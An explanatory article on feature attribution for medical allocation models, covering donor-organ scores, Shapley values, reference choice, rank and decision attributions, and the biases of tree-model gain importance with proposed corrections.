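# Feature attribution: finding which inputs drive a medical model's allocation decisions

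## Allocation models and what an attribution measures

Feature attribution methods explain a predictive model's output by giving each input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. An input, or feature, is one variable the model receives, such as a patient's age, a blood lactate result or a single pixel of a scan. Two neighbouring fields also use the word "attribution". Data attribution traces an output back to the training data, and component attribution traces it to internal parts of the model, such as single neurons (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Finding which patient data drive a decision requires attribution to inputs.

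Feature attribution is needed wherever a model helps decide which patients receive a scarce resource, such as an intensive-care bed or a donor organ. A patient who is turned down has reason to ask which entries in the record made the difference, and so does anyone who has to approve the model.

### From patient data to a bed or an organ

A model first turns patient data into a score, usually a predicted risk or benefit. An allocation rule (a cut-off, a ranking or a class) then turns scores into an allocation decision.

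Both steps are public in the American system for donor lungs. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the system, works through the arithmetic for three hypothetical candidates. Each candidate can earn up to 100 points across eight attributes, among them medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. For most attributes, a rating scale converts the candidate's value into a percentage, which is multiplied by a fixed weight. The composite score is the sum of the points. When a donor lung becomes available, the system ranks the medically eligible candidates from highest score to lowest, and the first on the list has the first chance to accept.

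Two of the eight attributes are themselves predictions. For medical urgency, a statistical model multiplies each of about a dozen patient characteristics by a coefficient and adds the products. In the guide's example of a 51-year-old with emphysema, age adds 1.44 to the sum and an 800-foot result on the six-minute walk test subtracts 0.80. A larger sum gives the candidate a lower survival curve, and the area under that curve is how many of the next 365 days the candidate can expect to live without a transplant.

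The weights are a policy choice and can change. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes an emergency action in which the board of the national transplant network raised the weight on placement efficiency, which rewards short distances, from 10 to 15. The board reduced all the other weights proportionally, including medical urgency from 25 to 23.6. This could lower the score of a candidate far from the donor hospital relative to that of a nearby one, even if neither patient's health changed.

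Some rules also bypass the score. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of Britain's blood and transplant service, ranks most adults by transplant benefit, which is expected survival with the particular liver on offer minus expected survival without a transplant. The score uses 21 patient characteristics and 7 donor characteristics, according to NHSBT's *FAQs for National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018). But super-urgent patients and several other groups come first regardless of benefit score, so no attribution for the score could explain why a liver went to one of them instead of an elective patient.

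For hospital beds, the two steps can be combined. Naser, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A cost-sensitive multiclass machine learning framework for postoperative neurosurgical triage (Neuro-TACTIC)*, trained a model on 1,072 patients to assign people to a ward, an intermediate unit or intensive care after planned brain surgery. An adjustable setting balances the harm of too little monitoring against the nursing that monitoring requires. At low values, the model sent almost everyone to the ward. The share sent to intermediate care peaked at a setting of about 0.5, and the share sent to intensive care climbed steeply above 1. Because the setting acts during training, the trade-off is built into the model rather than applied later as a cut-off. An attribution computed at one setting therefore describes the model trained at that setting and may not hold for a model trained at another.

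### How trees and networks compute an output

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single inputs. A made-up tree for sepsis might first test whether lactate is above 4 mmol/L, then test age on one branch and blood pressure on the other. Each patient follows one path to a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's output. During training, software tries many cut-points at each branching, keeps the one that most reduces the error, and then repeats the search within each branch.

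One tree is usually too crude, so practitioners combine many in a tree ensemble. In a boosted ensemble, training adds the trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier trees. Naser and colleagues used the version that Chen and Guestrin (2016) described in *XGBoost*. A patient lands in one leaf of every tree, and the model adds up the leaf scores. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is typically in log-odds, the scale on which many risk models add contributions before converting them to a probability. *Machine learning-based triage model for elderly traumatic brain injury patients* describes a patient with mild symptoms and stable vital signs whose total was −3.08, which, read as log-odds, is about a 4% chance of needing intensive care. Each step is simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out the role of age by reading several hundred trees that use it at different cut-points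 and after different earlier tests.

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function; a common one replaces negative totals with zero. The results feed the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, often one number per class. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions. This makes it hard to see how the network reaches its output, and *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) calls this opacity a pivotal obstacle to using such models in real care.

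Unlike trees, networks have a useful gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising lactate by 0.1 raises the output by 0.02, the slope for lactate is 0.2. The software that trains a network already computes gradients, so getting them takes little extra work. Gradients are useless for a tree because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Moving lactate from 3.1 to 3.2, for example, changes nothing unless a cut-point lies between the two values.

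### Local, global, and compared with whom

A local attribution explains one patient's output. A global attribution summarises a dataset or a whole model, often by averaging the sizes of many local ones. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* reports both. Across its patients, the ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin (two blood proteins) had the largest average attribution for predicted death in hospital (0.32), followed by a bedside sepsis score (0.15). These averages use absolute values, so they show how far an input tends to move the output but not in which direction. For one patient with a predicted mortality of 84%, the ratio contributed +0.31.

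Local attributions compare the patient with a reference, or baseline, which is an input or set of inputs such as an average patient or a sample of real ones. Most methods aim for additivity, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output for the patient minus the reference output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes additivity as the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

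The lung score is a simple example because its total is a sum, so attribution requires only subtraction. We can compare the 16-year-old among HRSA's three candidates, who scores 67.64, first with the 69-year-old and then with the 10-year-old.

| Attribute | Points of the 16-year-old | Attribution, reference aged 69 | Attribution, reference aged 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.17 | −3.06 | −1.63 |
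| Survival after transplant | 21.34 | +4.91 | +3.74 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | +2.61 | 0 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 4.72 | +4.27 | +4.22 |
| Height | 4.67 | +3.81 | +3.67 |
| Under 18 when listed | 18.89 | +18.89 | 0 |
| Earlier living donation | 0 | −4.72 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 13.14 | +0.25 | −1.62 |
| Total | 67.64 | +26.96 | +8.38 |

Being under 18 is by far the biggest reason the patient scores higher than the 69-year-old. It contributes nothing to the difference from the 10-year-old, where the antibodies contribute most. Both columns are correct, so the claim that "age status drives this patient's priority" is incomplete unless it names the reference.

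Few models split this cleanly into a separate contribution from each input. The American liver score, MELD 3.0, is still a short formula, printed in full in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). One of its terms multiplies the shortfall in blood sodium by the logarithm of bilirubin. The points from that term depend on sodium and bilirubin jointly, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide them between the two. A large tree ensemble or network can contain an enormous number of such joint effects. Attribution methods are, in large part, rules for dividing them up, so two methods with different rules can give different numbers for the same patient even when both are calculated correctly.

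### What the model uses, what predicts, what causes

People read attributions as answers to three questions: what this model uses, what predicts the outcome in the data, and what causes the outcome in the patient. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows the difference. The researchers fitted a linear model to American health-survey records for 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI).

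The model doesn't use BMI, so editing someone's BMI in the record can't change its prediction. An attribution that describes the model therefore has to give BMI zero, as the interventional version of the Shapley value did.

BMI still carries information about who dies because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs. Chen and colleagues also computed an observational version, which accounts for correlations between inputs in the data. This version gave BMI credit and reduced the other inputs' shares. That is a reasonable account of what predicts death in this population, but an auditor who took it as an account of the model would report that the model relies on a variable it never receives.

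An attribution does not show whether an input causes the outcome. In this model, higher blood pressure *lowers* the predicted risk of death, and the attribution correctly reports that effect on the prediction. Few doctors would conclude that raising a patient's blood pressure protects them. A more likely explanation is that severe illness lowers some patients' blood pressure, but the model cannot distinguish this from low blood pressure causing the illness.

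The kind of attribution an auditor needs identifies what the model uses. The term "interventional" can mislead, because it refers to changing the model's input, as if a clerk typed in a different blood pressure, rather than treating a patient. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Studies rarely state these assumptions, and real data satisfy them even more rarely.

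Chen and colleagues also tested what each version is good for. In a loan model, they reset applicants' inputs to the average one by one, in order of attribution. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, as expected if that ranking identifies the inputs that change the score. They then used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Both tests used linear models, and the second used an artificial outcome, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how large it would be in a hospital. Still, the interventional version seems better suited to someone contesting an allocation score, who, like the loan applicant, wants to know what would have changed it.

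Access to the model matters for the same reason. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating attributions from the data and predictions alone when nobody can query the model. The paper states that such attributions can only be true to the data. If a vendor refuses access, an auditor can still learn something from them, but not which inputs the model uses.

### Where the methods came from

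The oldest idea in use is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a cooperative game's winnings among its players satisfies four plausible conditions. For a model, the Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the output over all orders in which one can add the inputs. Tree models have their own measure, gain, which is the reduction in training loss credited to an input's splits. The idea behind it comes from statistics, in *Classification and Regression Trees*, which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984.

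Most of the other methods in common use date from 2016 and 2017. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one case. SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients followed in 2017. SHAP is a family of methods and software that computes or approximates Shapley values for model outputs. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions. Integrated gradients has roots in the same theory. Sarpong and Commey identify its formula with the Aumann–Shapley value, an established rule for sharing costs.

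The choice of attribution method depends partly on the type of model and how much access one has to it. Gain is defined only for tree models, and because it is computed during training, it describes the whole model, not a single patient. Permutation importance, the rise in a model's error when one shuffles an input's values between patients, works for any model but requires patients with known outcomes. For tree ensembles, the SHAP algorithm TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly and quickly. KernelSHAP in practice estimates them from a sample of input combinations. Both KernelSHAP and LIME need only the ability to feed in data and read the outputs, so they suit a closed commercial system that still accepts queries. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference back through a neural network layer by layer, so it needs access to the network's internals. Integrated gradients sums gradients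 along a path from the reference to the patient, so it works for neural networks and other models with usable gradients, but not for trees.

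## Choosing the output to explain and the comparison to make

To say which input drove a decision, an analyst first has to choose the output to explain and the reference to compare against. The output may be the log-odds, the probability, the class, the rank or the yes/no decision. Both choices come before the choice of method, and analysts who skip them get their software's defaults.

Suppose an intensive-care model adds up contributions in log-odds. A reference patient has log-odds of −2, which is a 12% risk of deteriorating on the ward. The patient being assessed has a higher lactate, which adds 1.5, and is older, which adds 0.5. The total is 0, or a 50% risk. The unit admits anyone with a risk of 45% or above, so it would admit this patient but not the reference patient.

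When the output is log-odds, lactate gets three times as much credit as age. When the output is probability, the credit depends on which input is added first. Lactate alone raises the risk from 12% to 38%, age alone raises it to 18%, and both together raise it to 50%. Lactate therefore adds 26 percentage points if it comes first and 32 if it comes second, while age adds 6 or 12. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 29 points to lactate and 9 to age, still a ratio of about 3 to 1.

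For the decision, the two inputs share the credit equally. Neither input alone brings the risk up to the cut-off (38% and 18%), so whichever is added second changes the decision and is given all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each input half. All three answers are correct. Lactate accounts for most of the risk, but without the extra years of age the patient would have stayed on the ward.

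### Log-odds, probability or class

Log-odds and probability nearly agree here because the risks are moderate. They diverge when a risk is close to 0 or 100%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a triage note with two redundant warning flags. Removing one flag can cut the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability only falls from 98.9% to 94.3%. On the probability scale the flag looks almost irrelevant, although the model relied heavily on it.

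Log-odds is therefore the better scale for finding out what evidence a model uses. It is also usually simpler, which is why *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses it to explain refused loans. But it inflates changes in tiny risks. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, though only the second is likely to matter when allocating a bed. Probability suits a clinician who has to weigh the risk itself.

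When a model has several classes, such as the ward, intermediate unit and intensive care in Naser and colleagues' model, the analyst must also choose which classes to compare. *System 1 Models* explains the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others combined, which answers "why intensive care rather than anywhere else?" Explaining the difference between two classes' scores answers a narrower question, such as "why intensive care rather than the intermediate unit?" An input that raises both scores equally then correctly gets no credit.

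### Explaining the decision itself

To attribute a decision, the analyst codes granting a bed as 1 and refusing one as 0. The decision's attributions then depend on the cut-off, even though the log-odds attributions stay at 1.5 and 0.5.

| Cut-off | What is enough for a bed | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Either input alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | Lactate alone | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | Only both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
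| 55% | Not even both | 0 | 0 |

The attributions are identical at cut-offs of 15% and 45%, but if the lactate result turned out to be a laboratory error, the patient would keep the bed at 15% and lose it at 45%.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) found the same result in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, using real loan data in a simulated lending system. The system refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, the researchers considered only loan amount and income, and changing either to the average would have secured approval. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, yet the Shapley values for the decision were 0.5 for each feature in both cases.

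Explaining the score can be more misleading. In one constructed example, three inputs produce a score of 22 against a cut-off of 1. The third input has the largest attribution for the score (10, against 6 for each of the others), but removing it leaves a score of 2, which is still above the cut-off, so the decision stays the same. In another example, an input gets zero attribution for the decision even though changing it alone would reverse the outcome. This happens because its effect is positive in some orders and negative in others, and these effects cancel.

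Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to list the smallest sets of inputs whose change would reverse the decision. In the lactate example with a cut-off of 45%, the list has two entries, because changing either lactate or age alone would reverse the decision. With a cut-off of 15%, it has one entry, because both would have to change. Someone contesting a decision needs this information, and a single number per input cannot convey it.

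Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often attributions for different outputs disagree. They simulated a million cases from a logistic model with two independent inputs, one varying twice as much as the other. With the average case at the cut-off, attributions for the log-odds and for the decision had opposite signs in about 22% of cases and disagreed about the most important input in 7%. Attributions for the log-odds and for the probability had opposite signs in 6% and disagreed about the most important input in 4%. These rates don't carry over to a hospital, because a model with dozens of correlated inputs could behave quite differently.

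Attributions for the log-odds and for the decision disagree partly because some inputs vary more between patients than others. Two inputs can add the same amount to a patient's log-odds, yet the one that varies more in the population gets more credit for the decision, because knowing its value nearly determines the outcome. Decision attributions also change abruptly at the cut-off, so two almost identical patients on either side of it can get very different explanations.

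Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output is used, which is the decision when a model accepts or refuses applicants. That seems right but incomplete. Given the problem with identical attributions, an auditor would do better to report both the log-odds attributions and the changes that would reverse the decision.

### The average patient, the last one admitted, or the rival

So far the reference has been an average patient. Suppose we could instead compare the patient in question with either of two others. The last patient admitted was much older but had a lower lactate. Another patient, who is competing for the one free bed, is a little younger and has the same high lactate.

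| Reference | Log-odds of reference | Difference to explain | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | −2.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Last patient admitted | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Rival for the bed | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Lactate is the main reason the patient's risk is higher than average. Compared with the last patient admitted, age counts in the opposite direction. Compared with the rival for the bed, age accounts for the whole difference in risk. If the rival's family asks why the bed went to someone else, an attribution against the average patient would suggest that lactate was the reason, which is false.

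*The Explanation Game* (2019) argued that the person seeking the explanation should choose the reference to pose a specific question. In a medical example from *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population produces attributions that heavily emphasize age and sex, but those two inputs no longer dominate when he is compared with other older men. Epidemiologists would normally want the comparison with older men, but it would be a poor choice for an auditor checking whether age affects access to beds, because it removes most of that effect.

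*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average output, when used as the comparison, may not match any real case. In a unit where half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 95% risk, the average is 50%, but no patient has that risk. The average also depends on whether it is calculated in log-odds or probabilities. Two reference patients with log-odds of 0 and 4 have average log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 88%, but the average of their probabilities is 74%, or 1.05 in log-odds. This calculation comes from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026).

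The last patient admitted is a more natural reference for someone who was refused, because that patient's score was roughly what was needed. Regulation B, the American rule that requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, describes a close equivalent, which is to compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. It also describes comparing the applicant with all applicants.

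Even among people near the cut-off, the choice of comparison group can change which input contributes most. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov used the same model to compare one refused applicant with two groups who had only just passed. The applicant had recently missed payments and was using 53% of the available credit. Missed payments contributed most to the gap between the applicant and a broad sample of those who had just passed, but credit use contributed most when the comparison was limited to people with payment histories more like the applicant's, who used 27% of their credit on average.

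Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar switch. One refused applicant wanted a loan $16,122 above the average, and reducing it to the average would have secured approval. But the amount was only $123 above what the researchers predicted for similar approved applicants. When they used that prediction as the comparison, the only reason for refusal was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

We can't choose between such references on mathematical grounds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the justification has to come from the explanation's purpose, the institution's rules and the values at stake. If a patient was refused a bed and wants to know what would have secured it, the best comparison is probably with similar patients who only just got one. A clinician describing how ill the patient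 is could reasonably use the average.

### Explaining a rank

Where a rule ranks patients, as the American lung system does, a higher score may not improve a patient's position. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with eight college applicants ranked on grades (weight 0.4), a test (0.4) and an essay (0.2). When the third-placed applicant's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her total rises from 4.4 to 4.6 and she stays third. Yet ranking on the essay alone produces the same top four in the same order as the full score, because the essay best separates those four from the rest. Among lung candidates, a heavily weighted attribute would have little influence on who came first if they all earned similar points on it.

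Their method computes Shapley values for the rank itself. It replaces some of a candidate's inputs with other candidates' values, puts the altered candidate back into the list and records the new position. A variant records only whether the candidate is among the top *k*, which suits decisions with a fixed number of places. The researchers tested the method on 189 computer science departments ranked on publications in four areas. For Texas A&M, in 34th place, interdisciplinary work raised the score most and theory lowered it. All four areas improved the department's rank, and systems research contributed most, about 21 positions.

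To explain why one candidate outranks another, Pliatsika and colleagues use the other candidate as the reference, as in the comparison with the rival patient. In their example, Georgia Tech ranked fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford had higher values in three of the four areas. The attribution correctly shows that Georgia Tech ranked higher because of its advantage in systems. This is the right comparison for two patients competing for one organ, and explaining the difference in their scores is enough if the higher score always wins. The rank is the output to explain when the question is how far an input moved someone along a whole waiting list.

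Someone may also want to know how much the policy weights, rather than the patient's data, affected a patient's position, for example after the American network raised the weight on short distances. Standke and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, define Shapley values for the weights, either for a candidate's change of position or for membership of the top *k*. With many attributes, exact calculation is often harder for top-*k* membership, but sampling can approximate both. With eight attributes, as in the lung score, exact calculation should be manageable.

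### When the number of beds changes

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines an allocation as the selection of *k* people out of *n*, so the outcome depends on *k* as well as on the scores. Suppose the patient at 50% and the rival at 40% are waiting with a third patient at 60%, and the unit now admits the highest-risk patients first. With two free beds, the patient at 50% gets one. If one bed closes, the unit refuses that patient.

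No score has changed, so lactate still contributes +1.5 and age +0.5 when compared against the average patient. The comparison with the rival is also unchanged. The effective cut-off has moved from between 40% and 50% to between 50% and 60%. The number of beds isn't an input to the model, so no attribution for the score can assign it any contribution.

Any quota acts as a cut-off that depends on who else is being considered. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a marketing system that selected the 1% of users most likely to be over 50, which in their sample meant those with a probability above 41.1%. A different sample would probably have given a different cut-off. In a hospital, the arrival of one very ill patient can raise the cut-off, just as closing a bed does.

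Attributions for the decision change with capacity, but they don't identify it as the cause. With two beds, lactate and age each get half the credit, since neither alone would put the patient ahead of the rival. With one bed, both get zero because the patient is refused, as the average patient would be. If the reference is "the last patient admitted", changing the number of beds can also change who that is.

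The direct way to find out whether scarcity decided a case is to rerun the allocation rule with the same patients and one more bed. If the refusal becomes an admission, the shortage was decisive, whatever the attributions for the score show. This test requires a record of how many beds were free and who else was waiting at the time, neither of which is in the refused patient's data.

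## Gain and other importance scores for tree models

Software for tree models can rank the inputs as soon as training ends, and this ranking is often the first evidence people offer about what drives a model. The ranking is usually based on gain, the reduction in training loss credited to an input's splits. Gain takes almost no computation, but it has faults that matter in an audit, and different programs define it differently.

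### How much one split gains

Suppose a split divides a group of patients into parts 1 and 2. In XGBoost, the boosted-tree software of Chen and Guestrin, the gain of that split is

gain = ½ × [ G₁² / (H₁ + λ) + G₂² / (H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)² / (H₁ + H₂ + λ) ] − γ

For the patients in each part, G is the sum of the slopes of the loss at their current predictions, and H is the sum of the curvatures. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual loss, the slope is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorated, 0 if not), and the curvature is the predicted probability times one minus that probability. If G is far from zero, the predictions for those patients are mostly wrong in the same direction, so a single correction would improve them. The constant λ shrinks the corrections, especially in small groups, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf.

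Multiplied by ½, the first two terms give the reduction in loss when each part of the group gets its own correction, and the third gives the reduction when the whole group shares one. Gain is the difference between these reductions, minus the penalty for splitting.

For example, a model might so far predict a 50% risk of deterioration for each of 20 patients, 10 of whom deteriorated. Splitting them at a lactate of 4 puts ten patients on each side. Eight of the patients above the split deteriorated, and two of those below it did. G is −3 above the split and +3 below, and H is 2.5 on both sides. With λ at 1 and γ at 0, the gain is 2.57. If five patients on each side had deteriorated, the gain would be zero.

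When the software searches for the best split, it tries sending patients with a missing value to each side and keeps the better choice. Part of an input's gain can therefore come from whether anyone measured it. If doctors order lactate tests mainly for patients who look ill, a high gain for lactate may partly reflect the doctors' suspicion rather than the test result.

### Four ways to add up the splits

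An ensemble may split on the same input hundreds of times, and there are several ways to turn those splits into one number. Total gain adds up the gains. Average gain divides that total by the number of splits. Split count ignores the gains altogether, and cover measures roughly how many patients pass through the input's splits. In this made-up model, the choice decides which input comes first:

| Input | Split count | Total gain | Share of total gain | Average gain |
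|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 90 | 36% | 3 |
| Lactate | 4 | 120 | 48% | 30 |
| On dialysis | 1 | 40 | 16% | 40 |

Age has the highest split count because the trees use it repeatedly for small refinements. Dialysis has the highest average gain because its only split removes a lot of error.

XGBoost's Python and R interfaces define gain differently. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, `get_score` with `importance_type='gain'` returns the average gain per split, while `'total_gain'` returns the sum. By default, the function returns the number of splits that use each input. In R, XGBoost's *Feature importance* page defines the "Gain" column of `xgb.importance` as each input's share of the total gain. For the model above, Python's "gain" would rank dialysis first, R's "Gain" would rank lactate first, and Python's default would rank age first. A paper that reports "XGBoost feature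 importance" without naming the setting could be referring to any of these three scores.

When a model has several classes, the R function combines them all in one importance list unless the analyst selects the trees for one class. In the neurosurgical model described earlier, whose developers reported gain, an input that mainly separates the ward from the other classes could therefore top the combined list while contributing little to the choice of intensive care.

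### Fever and cough

More seriously, an input's gain can fall when the model relies on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. Each of the four combinations of symptoms occurs in a quarter of the patients, and the predictions match the outcomes exactly.

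| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |
| First split | Fever | Cough |
| Gain of fever | 400 | 800 |
| Gain of cough | 800 (67%) | 625 (44%) |

Gain here is the reduction in mean squared error, the measure *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used for an earlier version of the example. Before any split, the best single prediction in Model A is the average, 20, which gives a mean squared error of 1,200. Splitting on fever leaves no error among patients without fever, but those with fever still have outcomes of 0 or 80. The overall error falls to 800, so fever's gain is 400. Splitting on cough then removes the remaining 800.

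In Model B, the initial error is 1,425. Cough now has an effect of its own, so the tree splits on it first. This reduces the error to 800, so cough's gain is 625. The split on fever then removes the remaining 800, which is fever's gain. Cough's gain has fallen from 800 to 625, although cough matters more than before.

The cause is the order of the splits. Most of the error comes from the joint effect of the two symptoms, and a tree can't remove that error until it has split on both, so the input it splits on second gets the credit. Even in Model A, where the two symptoms play identical roles, cough gets twice as much gain as fever.

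Split count fails in the same way, with cough's count falling from two to one. Both trees split three times because training kept a nearly useless second split among patients without the symptom used in the first split. Cough's average gain correctly rises from 400 to 625, but only because the nearly useless split lowers its average in Model A. If we prune those splits, the average falls from 800 to 625, as the total does.

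Two hand-built trees show that this can happen, but not how often. The order of splits will vary across an ensemble of several hundred trees, which may even out some of the credit. Still, a hospital that compares gain charts before and after an update could conclude that the new model relies less on an input when it actually relies on it more.

### What gain leaves out

Gain has no sign because the formula squares G, so an input that raises patients' scores can have the same gain as one that lowers them by as much. If Model B subtracted its points instead of adding them, the gains would be the same. An allocation model with a high gain for age may therefore favour older patients, younger patients, or older patients in one part of the age range and younger patients in another.

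Gain also scores inputs only for the model as a whole, not for individual patients. Lundberg and colleagues describe a local counterpart, the Saabas method, which follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each input with the change in average output at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's average goes from 20 to 40 at fever and from 40 to 80 at cough, so cough gets 40. Model B's average goes from 25 to 50 at cough and from 50 to 90 at fever, so cough gets only 25. The Saabas method therefore has the same fault as gain, since it gives cough less credit in the model that depends on it more.

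Finally, gain is calculated on the training data, where even a useless input appears to help. In the earlier 20-patient example, a meaningless split would gain 0.29 if chance put six of the ten patients who deteriorated on one side and four on the other. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) proved in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* that, without the penalties λ and γ, a split's training gain can never be negative. No losses therefore offset these chance gains, and a useless input's total gain builds up as more splits use it.

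### Inputs with many possible split points

Training keeps the best cut it finds, so the more cuts an input offers, the better its best one is likely to look by chance. An input with two values, such as sex as most records store it, offers one cut. Lactate offers 999 cuts among 1,000 patients with different results. An unordered input with 20 categories can in principle divide patients into two groups in 524,287 ways.

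Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested this on random forests, which average many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. They simulated 120 cases with five inputs, all unrelated to the outcome. One input was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, the forests' equivalent of gain strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories.

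*Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) reports the same pattern with 1,000 cases per run and warns that gender could look unimportant beside age even when it is a powerful predictor. This error would give false reassurance in an audit for sex discrimination.

Gain is also biased in boosted trees. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended weakly on a binary input, then added two noise inputs, one with six categories and one continuous. Both received more gain than the binary input. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) argues that building trees in sequence makes the bias more evident.

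*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that when no input is related to the outcome, the continuous inputs together receive all the importance as the dataset grows, provided that the trees have limited depth and don't split very small groups. The paper also analyses an outcome made up of a continuous input, a binary input and random noise, each contributing equally to its variation. In fully grown trees, the continuous input gets two thirds of the importance and the binary input gets one third. Once a tree has split on the binary input, it can't split on it again in that branch, so it fits the noise by splitting the continuous input more and more finely.

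### Corrections for the bias

Some corrections change how the trees grow. Strobl and colleagues recommended forests that first test which input is associated with the outcome and then look for a cut-point. This removed the bias when each tree used a sample drawn without replacement, but running tests at every split is slow. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a corrected score for random forests that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary one.

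Li and Melikechi's remedy is to add a tiny random number to every categorical input before training, so that the trees can split it at as many points as a continuous one. They tested this on data from 306 patients with bladder cancer, using 425 inputs to predict survival to 18 months. Cancer stage is an established predictor, but its median rank over 50 runs was 36th with an ordinary random forest, compared with first when the noise was added.

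This result doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees. In simulations with 25 continuous and 25 binary inputs, the researchers measured the chance that a relevant input would outrank an irrelevant one. In the simplest setting, the added noise raised that chance from 0.80 to 0.94 for random forests, but for XGBoost it went from 0.86 to 0.84. The noise did help XGBoost when the researchers combined XGBoost's importance scores with a separate procedure for limiting false discoveries.

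Zhang and colleagues' correction can be applied to a boosted model that has already been trained. Ordinary gain squares G, so it counts a chance pattern in the training data twice. Their "unbiased gain" instead multiplies the training G by the G from patients held out of training. The product is large for a real pattern because it appears in both sets. A chance pattern in the training data is unrelated to the held-out data, so its products are equally likely to be positive or negative and average zero. In tests on 60 datasets, unbiased gain was on average better at selecting useful inputs than ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP.

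The newest proposal, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), deals with leaves that contain few patients. It calculates how far an attribution could move if the training data had included a few more patients with unknown outcomes. In a leaf with one death among two patients, two extra patients could move the death rate from 50% to anywhere between 25% and 75%. In a leaf with 30 deaths among 60, the rate would stay between 48% and 52%. Attributions that rest on tiny leaves therefore get wide intervals, which the researchers use to discount uninformative inputs. The method covers single trees and random forests, but not yet XGBoost.

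Whether any of these corrections suits an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the trained model split on the noise inputs, so changing them would change its predictions. Unbiased gain gives them zero because they don't help to predict new cases. Zero is the right value for choosing inputs for a new model, but it would hide the fact that a patient's score depended on noise. Adding noise to the inputs requires retraining, so the improved ranking describes the new model and not the one that made the decisions.

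### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one input's values between patients, avoids several of these faults. It does not depend on the order of splits, and the analyst can compute it on patients who were not in the training data.

In the fever-and-cough example, shuffling either symptom raises Model A's mean squared error by 1,600 on average, because the two symptoms play identical roles. In Model B, shuffling fever still raises the error by 1,600, but shuffling cough raises it by 2,050, so permutation importance correctly ranks cough first, as the Shapley value does.

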